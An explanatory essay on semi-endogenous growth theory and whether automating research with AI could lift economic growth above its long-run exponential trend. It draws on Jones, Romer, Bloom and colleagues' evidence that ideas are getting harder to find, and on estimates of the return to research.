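# AI research and economic growth: could growth rise above its long-run exponential trend?

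## The argument in outline, and the ideas it rests on

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, and economists usually measure it per person. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. It departed from that trend during the Great Depression but later returned to it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, observes that electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet were all invented over the same period, apparently without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI, treats this observation as a reason to expect only modest effects from AI for some time.

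Forecasts differ enormously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects about half a percent of extra growth in total over a decade. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) reports both forecasts in its summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom. Most economists' forecasts are much closer to Acemoglu's. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for total US output to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.7 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the long run. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still gave a median forecast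 of only 3.5 percent for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their 80 percent range as 1 to 7 percent. The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect economic growth than about how fast AI will improve.

Economists who take seriously the possibility of growth rising above its trend tend to start from the automation of research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, to slow the process. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition under which automating AI research would make growth explosive. The record of steady growth is also weaker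 evidence against a rise than it seems. Jones (2026), in slides also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that electricity and the semiconductor may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest invention to keep it at 2 percent, a view he describes as pessimistic. Steady growth is also fairly new. World growth rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution, which is why Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe constant exponential growth as "a recent historical anomaly".

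### Growth rates, and three claims that sound alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Income that starts at y and grows at rate g reaches y(1 + g)^t after t years. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which gives 35 years at 2 percent and ten years at 7 percent. The rule is less accurate at high rates. At 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is about 2.6. Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Over 150 years, income grows almost twentyfold at 2 percent and more than eightyfold at 3 percent.

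When someone predicts that AI will "raise growth", they may mean any of three things.

The mildest is a level effect, in which income rises to a higher path and then grows at the old rate. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and if it all became free tomorrow, output would rise once and then grow as before. Conversable Economist reports a larger example from Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of everything that goes into production. Total output rises by 19 percent, which is a large gain but still a one-time one.

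A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate, which then stays constant. Super-exponential growth means the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The table uses made-up numbers to show how an income of 100 would change under each claim.

| Path of income | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 2 percent a year | 100 | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 |
| Level effect: 20 percent extra, spread over the first decade, then 2 percent a year again | 100 | 146 | 178 | 217 | 265 |
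| Growth effect: 4 percent a year throughout | 100 | 148 | 219 | 324 | 480 |
| Super-exponential: 2 percent a year in the first decade, with the rate doubling every decade | 100 | 122 | 180 | 390 | 1,719 |

At year 10, the level effect and the growth effect are almost impossible to tell apart, and the accelerating economy is exactly where it would have been with no change. We could therefore learn very little from ten years of data about which path an economy is on.

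Level effects can also raise growth for a very long time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that more than 80 percent of US growth in income per person since 1950 came from changes that, in his model, raise only the level of income in the long run: more schooling, a larger share of people in work and in research, and less talent wasted through discrimination. None of these can continue forever, since people can spend only so many years in school, for example. An AI boom could likewise raise only the level of income in the long run and still lift growth for decades.

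The literature uses the word "explosive" in two ways. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses it for growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Davidson and colleagues use it for super-exponential growth, whatever the rate. Steady growth of 35 percent a year is therefore explosive only in the older sense, while growth that keeps rising slowly, from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent and so on, is explosive only in the newer sense.

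Some super-exponential paths reach infinity on a definite date, which is what a singularity means in a growth model. The accelerating path in the table reaches absurdly large numbers, but they stay finite. Suppose instead that income takes 35 years to double, then 17½, then 8¾, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Those intervals add up to 70 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 70. As Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in the first version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, physics rules out both this and eternal exponential growth. It is still worth debating whether an economy might follow such a curve for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

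### Where rising income comes from

Output per head can rise because more people work, because they have more schooling or more machines, or because the technology they use gets better. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined, is the usual measure of technology for a whole economy. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the part explained by growth in inputs from total output growth.

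In Jones's rough breakdown of the 2 percent growth in the United States since the 1950s, schooling contributed 0.5 percentage points a year and the rising share of people in work contributed 0.2. Capital grew in step with output, so it added nothing of its own. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP, a higher figure than a conventional measure would give because Jones credits technology with the extra machines it makes worth buying. He attributes 0.3 of those points to a better allocation of people and resources, though he calls that number very uncertain, and the last full point to new ideas. Ideas therefore directly explain about half of growth in this breakdown.

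They get more attention than that share suggests because of a property economists call nonrivalry. Most things are rival. A surgeon who is operating on one patient cannot operate on another, but a design or a recipe has no such limit. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a survey of the work that won Romer a Nobel Prize, uses one of his favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, can save a child who is dying of diarrhoea. Millions of families can use the recipe without leaving less of it for anyone else.

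Now think of a factory that makes computers. To double its output, build an identical factory across the road, with identical machines and equally good workers. Nobody has to invent the computer again, because the second factory can use the first one's blueprints. Write A for technology and X for all the rival inputs together, so that output is Y = F(A, X). The second factory shows that

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

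Doubling the objects alone already doubles output. If better technology is worth anything at all, doubling the technology as well must do more than that:

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns. In the simplest case, where output is Y = A × X, doubling both A and X quadruples output. If X is the number of workers, output per worker equals A, the whole stock of ideas, because all workers can use the same ideas at once. The first spreadsheet program, for example, helped every office that had a computer, whereas one more computer helps one worker. In the standard model, adding machines alone cannot keep income per person growing, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before.

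Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes technology as nonrival but partially excludable, because a patent or trade secret lets the inventor charge for an idea. Firms hire researchers because they expect to earn that income.

A trained AI model is nonrival in Romer's sense, like a recipe, because it is a file that any number of data centres can load. But each AI copy, meaning one running instance of the model, needs chips and electricity, which are rival because what one copy uses is unavailable to others. A human researcher's skill can't be copied like a file, and training a second person to the same standard takes decades.

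### The argument in six premises

The case for acceleration combines these ideas. Its first three premises describe the past, and the other three concern what AI might change.

1. New ideas come from research effort, whether people or machines supply it. This fails if progress depends mainly on what firms learn by making and selling things, because extra researchers would soon run out of fresh experience to work from.

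2. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Chip makers doubled the density of transistors about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end, Jones reports, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The premise is wrong if the real obstacle is that experiments have to follow one another in sequence, and in that case adding AI researchers would not help much either.

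3. Growth in the number of researchers has offset the rising difficulty, which is why growth has held steady instead of fading. It would be a mistake to credit the researchers if profit sets the pace of invention, since a firm that expects a rival to overtake its product within months has little reason to develop it, however many researchers it could hire.

4. AI copies can multiply faster than people. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Trammell and Korinek calculate, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, and that capacity had been doubling about every ten months; a human population growing at 1 percent a year takes 70 years to double. All those copies would add little if AI could not do some essential part of research.

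5. Better software makes each copy cheaper and more capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so software that halves the computing power a copy needs will double the workforce without a single new chip. The danger to this premise is that the easy gains run out, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists some that researchers can collect only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

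6. Higher output pays for more chips and more software research. There is room for this to grow, since in 2024 information-processing equipment took less than 2 percent of US GDP. It stops working if production comes to depend on something that investment cannot multiply, with land the obvious candidate.

Together, the premises describe a loop in which more ideas raise output, output pays for more AI systems, and these systems find more ideas. Davidson argues that the economy once ran on a similar loop, with people in place of AI systems, and that it ended in the late nineteenth century when richer families began to have fewer children.

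Someone could accept all six premises and still expect growth to settle down again. Premise 2 slows growth, so growth accelerates only if the loop is strong enough to outweigh it. For the economy as a whole, estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite imply that doubling cumulative research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in technology. At that rate, they conclude, automating only research would not sustain even constant exponential growth without a growing population. Growth would be fast while large amounts of computing power were being added to research, and perhaps somewhat faster than before afterwards if the population kept growing. They think the return to research effort is far higher in semiconductors and probably higher in AI software, which is why much of the argument depends on measuring that return.

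## How research effort turns into growth when ideas get harder to find

The figure of a third of a doubling is a ratio of two exponents in a single equation, the idea production function. This equation gives the speed at which technology improves, and it has two inputs: the research effort under way and the level of technology already reached. Jones builds his 2021 account of growth on it:

growth of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

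The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of technology. R, on the right, is research effort adjusted for quality, so a brilliant chemist counts for more than a mediocre one.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only 1.4 times as fast, because some of the added researchers pursue the same drug or patent as others. This loss comes from people working at the same time, so the original team would get the full benefit of double the work if it worked for twice as long.

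The term A^(−β) represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. Each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces if β is 1, and divides it by 2^3.1, or about 8.6, if β is 3.1. The last symbol, δ, is a constant for the general productivity of research.

Many papers write the equation for the absolute amount of new technology per year instead of the percentage:

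new technology per year = δ R^λ A^φ

Dividing both sides by A turns the left-hand side into a growth rate and the last term into A^(φ−1), so the two equations are the same, with β = 1 − φ. The second form makes β easier to interpret. When φ is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers find more, as calculus helped physicists. When φ is negative, discoveries get harder because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones. When β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps and the yearly additions to technology get larger, but too slowly to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the whole US economy, assuming λ is 1. That makes φ about −2, so even improvements of a fixed absolute size have been getting harder.

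### Why steady growth needs growing effort

On a balanced growth path every quantity grows at a constant percentage rate. Finding the path takes three steps.

1. When quantities with exponents are multiplied together, their growth rates add up, each weighted by its exponent. The right-hand side of the idea production function therefore grows at λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A). The constant δ adds nothing.
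2. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. If that rate is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too, so its own growth is zero. Hence λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A).
3. Dividing by β gives growth of A = (λ/β) × (growth of R), or r × (growth of R).

If β = 3.1 and λ = 1, r is about 0.32, so when research effort grows 4 percent a year, TFP grows about 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, technology doubles about every 54 years, and research effort multiplies by 8.6 in that time. After two doublings, research effort is more than 70 times its original level. To sustain TFP growth of 10 percent a year, research effort would have to keep growing 31 percent a year.

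The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant δ, so an AI tool that raises research productivity once has only a level effect. Suppose an AI assistant makes every researcher twice as productive and then never improves. TFP growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, but researchers also work through the easier ideas sooner. After about ten years, the growth rate has fallen halfway back. Eventually, technology is 25 percent higher than it would have been without the assistant, and it grows at 1.3 percent again.

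How long such a boost lasts depends heavily on β. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2 percent would take 14 years to move halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips. A boost that takes two centuries to fade halfway is permanent for practical purposes, so the distinction between level effects and growth effects matters much less in a field with a low β.

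Now suppose research effort stops growing and stays where it is. With β = 3.1, TFP growth falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.4 percent after 50 years. The reason is easiest to see by adding up research over time. When λ is 1, the idea production function implies that technology depends only on the total amount of research ever done:

A^β = β δ × (cumulative research effort)

If research effort has been growing at 4 percent a year for a long time, cumulative effort equals 25 years of work at today's pace. If effort then stays constant, the total doubles in the next 25 years, doubles again in the following 50, and again in the 100 after that. Each doubling raises technology by the same 25 percent, since a doubling of cumulative effort produces r, or about a third, of a doubling of technology. Technology therefore grows more slowly over time, because each year's work adds a smaller fraction to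 the total.

### Where the growth in research effort comes from

Research effort is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. The share can rise for decades, but it cannot pass 100 percent, so in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population does. If n is the rate of population growth, then

long-run growth of A = r × n

This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research, which the model explains, but only "semi" endogenous because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the simplest version takes as given. Jones notes that William Nordhaus derived the result in 1969, before the theory had its name. From the standpoint of Romer's later work, the result looked like something of a limitation.

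With r at about a third and the population growing 1 percent a year, technology should improve by only a third of a percent a year. Yet Jones credits new ideas with a full percentage point of annual US growth since the 1950s. He explains the difference by a rise in the share of people doing research. If the labour force grew 1 percent a year and that share grew 2 percent, then research effort grew 3 percent, and a third of that is 1 percent. The 2 percent is the weak part of this explanation, because Jones did not measure it but chose it to make the calculation give 1 percent. He also suspects that statistics undercount research, since they usually leave out work such as starting a new firm.

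The relevant population is the combined population of all countries whose researchers contribute new ideas. Luxembourg and Singapore grow mainly by using ideas from elsewhere, so we shouldn't expect their own birth rates to explain their incomes.

Jones thinks that better human researchers are unlikely to take the place of more researchers. If a year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent, twenty years will more than double it, but the next generation also gets twenty years and ends up no more productive. For quality to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents have twice the skills would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence that they do. This argument depends on the length of a human life, so it does not apply to software.

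### Romer's model and Jones's change to it

In Romer's model, in the version published in 1990, λ is 1 and β is 0. The idea production function shrinks to

growth of A = δ R

and a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same education a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can use everything that other engineers have worked out in between. In his equation her output of new designs rises in exact proportion to the stock of existing designs, and that exactness is what keeps growth going.

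Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose exact proportionality partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He thought theory could not settle whether they were, because the question was empirical.

Romer held the supply of skilled people fixed. If research effort grows instead, his equation implies that the growth rate must grow with it. As Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, steady population growth would then make the growth rate of income itself rise exponentially. Nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) explained that he changed the model because its prediction that a larger research effort means faster growth did not fit the record of the industrial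 economies. In a companion article from the same year, which he summarises in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he argued more generally that because US growth rates show no large lasting changes, whatever sets the long-run rate must not have changed much either, unless several large changes happened to cancel out.

Jones fixed this by letting β be greater than 0. His model then matches the data, in which research effort grows while economic growth stays steady, but policy has much less power. A subsidy that permanently moves more people into research raises the growth rate permanently in Romer's model, whereas in Jones's it raises growth temporarily and leaves income on a higher path.

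Jones later added a theoretical objection. If constant research effort is enough for exponential growth in knowledge, income would keep growing even if knowledge were rival, like machines or land. Nonrivalry, the idea for which Romer is most admired, would then be unnecessary for growth. It becomes essential when β is above 0, because a larger population finds more ideas and each person gains from the whole stock instead of a share of it.

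The next table holds research effort fixed and varies only β. Technology starts at 100 and grows at 2 percent a year, compounding continuously.

| β | Growth at start | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Technology in year 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 1,600 |
| 0 (Romer) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 448 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 306 |
| 3.1 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 175 |

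When β is below 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier, so growth speeds up even with a constant number of researchers. In this example, technology reaches a singularity in year 100. When β is above 0, growth fades towards zero, but technology still eventually passes any given level. Almost all the evidence suggests that β itself is above 0. The top row is still relevant because if AI does the research and better technology means more or better AI, research effort rises with A, and the combined effect can be the same as that of a negative β.

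Over a long enough time, Romer's model does need β to be exactly 0, as critics often stress, but a tiny β would take an extremely long time to matter. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and research effort is fixed, a β of 0.01 would take 5,000 years to halve the growth rate. Romer similarly defended the model by saying that assumptions about the far future had little bearing on what he wanted to study. The stronger objection is that measured values of β are far above 0.01. Even the low value for chips, 0.2, would have halved the 35 percent annual growth in transistor density in about 14 years if research effort had stayed constant.

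Alwyn Young proposed another way to repair Romer's model in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. In his model, a larger population brings a wider range of products, each with its own research team. If the population doubles, the number of products doubles too, so each team stays the same size and each product keeps improving at the same rate. Growth no longer accelerates as the population rises, and it can continue when the population is constant.

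Jones objects that Young's version requires two coincidences where Romer's required one. Within each product β must be 0, and the number of products must also rise exactly in line with population. If the number of products rises more slowly, the teams get bigger and growth accelerates. If it rises faster, the teams shrink, improvement within each product slows toward zero, and the remaining growth is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's own model. He also reports that ideas have been getting harder to find within single technologies and single firms, where Young's version assumes they don't.

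### The exponential in the population equation

Jones's model is open to a similar objection. It explains exponential growth in income by exponential growth in population, but it assumes the population growth. Romer assumed that, with a fixed number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows in proportion to its size. Jones seems to have moved this proportionality from ideas to population, where fewer readers will question it.

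Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, accepts that every model of sustained growth is linear somewhere, meaning that some quantity must grow in proportion to its own size. Robert Lucas assumed this of human skills, and other economists assumed it of capital. Jones asks for a convincing reason for the assumption, whichever quantity it applies to.

Jones gives two reasons for assuming exponential population growth. The first is that population growth is a historical fact, so an economist can take it as given and ask what it implies for income. The second is that living things reproduce in proportion to their number. Each bacterium divides in two, for example, so a colony twice as large produces twice as many new cells while its nutrients last. Ideas have no comparable mechanism, and nothing about discovery requires that twice as much knowledge yield exactly twice as many new ideas.

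This is a good defence of the equation's form. If each couple has three children, a country with twice as many couples has twice as many births. The same argument is a much weaker defence of the growth rate in the equation, because the bacteria stop multiplying when the nutrients run out, and people can decide to have fewer children. If each couple has one child, births are still proportional to the number of couples, but the population shrinks exponentially.

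Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers a shrinking population, since women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. In standard models, living standards then stagnate as the population dwindles. This is worse than having a constant number of researchers, because the total amount of research ever done becomes finite. If research effort had been growing at 4 percent a year and now began to shrink by 1 percent a year, with β at 3.1 and λ at 1, all future research would add up to 100 years of work at today's pace, on top of the 25 years' worth already done. Cumulative effort could therefore reach at most five times its current level, and technology would level off about 68 percent above where it is now.

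## More researchers, the same growth: the evidence since 1930

The values of β used so far come mostly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. The paper tests Romer's assumption that β is 0. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. This ratio stays constant as technology advances if Romer is right and falls if he is wrong.

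To measure research effort, they divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of college-educated men. If that average is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 researchers, even if half of the money goes on equipment. If pay and spending both double, the count stays at 100. Dividing by consumer prices instead would count higher pay for researchers as extra research. Because pay rises with technology, research productivity would then seem to fall even in an economy where Romer's assumption held exactly. Using pay also roughly adjusts for talent, since a laboratory can pay weaker researchers less, so they add less to the count.

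### The whole economy

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compare TFP growth in each decade with national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort grew 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth was somewhat lower at the end than at the beginning. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, since research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 23 even if TFP growth had held steady.

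β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. With research productivity falling 5.1 percent a year and TFP growing about 1.5 percent, β is 3.4. The estimate depends somewhat on how pay is measured. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) reports a β of 2.5 if pay for a graduate of constant quality is assumed to have grown 1 percent a year faster than the statistics show, and 2.6 if GDP per person is used in place of pay. These values put the return to research, r, between 0.29 and 0.40. The earlier examples used an r of 0.32, which corresponds to a β of 3.1.

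All these figures assume that λ is 1, so that researchers never duplicate each other's work. This assumption hardly affects r, because on a balanced growth path r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, whatever λ is. If λ is 0.5, β must be half as large too, so their ratio stays the same.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis for individual technologies because an economy-wide average can't show whether research became harder within each field.

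For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also research many other things, so the paper uses each firm's patents to estimate how much of its spending concerned semiconductors. The total gives the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's Law, the doubling of transistor density every two years. The rise is 8-fold under the strictest definition of relevant research and 26-fold under the broadest. Counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure is a poor measure of chip research as a whole.

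Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet β is only about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35), because density grew by 35 percent a year. The industry went through its opportunities quickly because it kept adding researchers, and Bloom and colleagues think it did so because almost every other industry wanted better chips. A β of 0.2 gives an r of 5, so each doubling of cumulative research has gone with about five doublings of density, a 32-fold improvement. In the whole economy, the same doubling raises TFP by about 25 percent.

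The results for crops are much closer to those for the economy. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Over the four decades to 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold and the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. When Bloom and colleagues also count research on pesticides and other crop protection, research effort on corn grew only 5-fold and its productivity fell 12-fold. For each crop, the table gives figures for seed research alone and for seed research plus crop protection. The last column is 1/β, since λ is 1.

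| Field and measure of progress | Growth in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 23-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips, transistor density | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, yield per acre | 23-fold; 5-fold | 7.2; 4.5 | 0.1; 0.2 |
| Soybeans, yield per acre | 23-fold; 7-fold | 6.3; 3.8 | 0.2; 0.3 |
| Wheat, yield per acre | 6-fold; 2-fold | 6.8; 3.7 | 0.1; 0.3 |
| Cotton, yield per acre | 11-fold; 1.7-fold | 2.5; −0.9 | 0.4; not meaningful |
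| Listed firms over three decades, sales | 4-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Cotton is the exception. With crop protection included, its research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure absolute rather than percentage gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. They therefore give no β for medicine. Pharmaceutical research effort grew 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until it rose late in the period. New drugs per unit of research fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of the 1970 level by 2014.

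They also compare the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one for cancer, and from around 16 years to less than one for breast cancer. In the decade before 1985, however, research productivity had risen substantially for both. From 1975 to 2006, years of life saved per cancer publication of any kind fell only by a factor of 1.2. In some fields, ideas seem to get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

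Research on chips, crops and cancer might not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at firms on the US stock market, using sales growth as a stand-in for new ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity fell 9-fold on average. It rose in about 12 percent of the firms and was roughly constant in 4 percent. This evidence is weaker than the case studies because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, although research productivity fell almost as much when Bloom and colleagues included those firms.

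### Why a return of 5 differs so much from a return of 0.32

Suppose that better technology raised research effort in the same proportion, as it might if chips did the research and a better chip cost no more than the old one. With r at 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of a doubling. That adds a third of a doubling to research effort, which raises technology by about another tenth of a doubling, and so on until the gains fade away. With r at 5, each round of gains is larger than the one before. The gains shrink whenever r is below 1, as it is in most of the table's estimates. The argument therefore depends heavily on the return to research on AI software, which the table does not cover.

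The figure of 5 for chips also depends on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, five doublings of density would be two and a half doublings of usefulness, and r would be 2.5. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues use the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of density and get a β of 0.3, so r is a little over 3, still far above 1. The same problem affects any comparison between fields, because doubling corn yields and doubling transistor density have very different effects on the economy.

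### Other explanations for the falling figures

Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt built models in the same family as Young's, in which research on each product can stay as productive as ever even though research productivity appears to fall in the national figures. The case studies are evidence against this explanation. If it were right, a constant number of researchers working on corn should have kept yields growing at a constant rate, but the corn figures are far from that pattern.

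A defender of these models could still object that "corn" is too broad a category, since Peretto treats each firm as a separate product and more and more firms may be breeding corn. This is another reason Bloom and colleagues examined individual firms, where research productivity also fell. They acknowledge that inventing entirely new products might be as easy as ever, if all the growth in research went into improving old ones. They consider this unlikely and know of no growth model in which the number of researchers working on new products stays constant as the population grows.

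Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that researchers have changed as well as ideas, because research took in less talented people as it expanded. Research talent can't be observed directly, so they infer it from pay. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of US workers with a college degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent, and pay among graduates became more unequal, as one would expect if the newer graduates were weaker on average. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs also earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to choosing another job are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu use their model to estimate that average research ability fell by 49 percent. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates reflects ability.

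In a 2026 appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not rely on pay. They compare two long-running surveys of Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent evidence. If each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, equally talented inventors would also look less productive early in their careers.

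If they are right, research effort grew only about 1.4 percent a year after adjusting for ability, while their count of researchers grew 2.6 percent. With TFP growing 1.5 percent a year, the adjustment lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just past the dividing line. Copies of one AI model would all be equally able, so an AI workforce could grow without lowering its average ability.

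The wage method of Bloom and colleagues already allows for some of this decline in talent, since weaker researchers earn less. It misses a decline in the quality of graduates in general, because that would also lower the average pay by which they divide spending. When they test pay growing 1 percent a year faster, which is close to Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment, β is still 2.5. Most of the difference between that and Ekerdt and Wu's 0.93 therefore comes from other differences in method. Ekerdt and Wu count people and start in 1960, while Bloom and colleagues count spending, start in 1930 and include the slowdown in TFP growth itself. Adjusting for talent alone raises r for the economy from about 0.3 to 0.4 in Bloom and colleagues' figures and from 0.58 to 1.08 in Ekerdt and Wu's.

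A more fundamental objection is that growth may be a poor measure of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to nearly all private US employers from 1977 onward and examined the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. A firm that spent 10 percent more on R&D tended to get 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Firms with faster-growing patent portfolios also had faster-growing sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of firms' growth that was unrelated to their own patents did decline, especially after 2002.

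Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and a patent can cover anything from a trivial change to an invention that starts a new industry. Fort and colleagues address part of this problem by also counting citations and unusually original patents, which gave similar results. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Both findings can therefore be true, since researchers may be producing more patents per dollar while the economy gets less growth per researcher.

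For the argument about AI, this changes how to interpret r more than it changes the value of r. The r of 0.32 covers the whole path from research to TFP, including any obstacles after the invention. If those obstacles are regulation, weak competition or firms learning less from each other, they would also limit the growth from an AI that multiplied inventions. But a government might be able to remove these obstacles, whereas it could not make discoveries easy again if the easy ones had run out.

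Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog commentary on the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that the next doubling took many more researchers than the first. This is fair for chips, since each researcher now adds more than a million times as many transistors per chip as in 1971, and only the percentage gain has shrunk. The objection doesn't apply to the economy as a whole, where β is above 1 on most estimates and even gains of a fixed absolute size have become harder. In any case, the percentage gain is what matters here, because income grows by percentages.

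Finally, the data are poor. TFP rises when workers move to better-run firms, even if nobody invents anything. Firms may also do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower research productivity without making ideas any harder to find. R&D statistics may have missed more research in the early years than they do now. American growth also draws on foreign research, but including it would not make Romer's assumption fit the data, since the number of researchers in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, warns that scarce data and the strong correlation between research inputs and outputs can make such estimates highly uncertain or unreliable. The evidence that β is above 0 is strong, because research effort has risen so much in so many fields while growth has not, but the evidence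 for any exact value is much weaker. For the whole economy, an r anywhere from 0.3 to about 1 is defensible.

### Why growth should slow without AI

Population growth sets the long-run growth rate in semi-endogenous theory, but it explains little of the growth so far. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s to population growth. He attributes 0.7 points to the rising share of people in research and the rest to schooling, employment and better use of talent, but none of these four can rise indefinitely.

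Schooling is the clearest case. The average American had about four years of education in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century. Since the 1990s, the share of young people who finish high school has levelled off at about 85 percent, and the share who complete a four-year degree at about a third. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to 62 percent as more women took jobs, but it can't exceed 100 percent.

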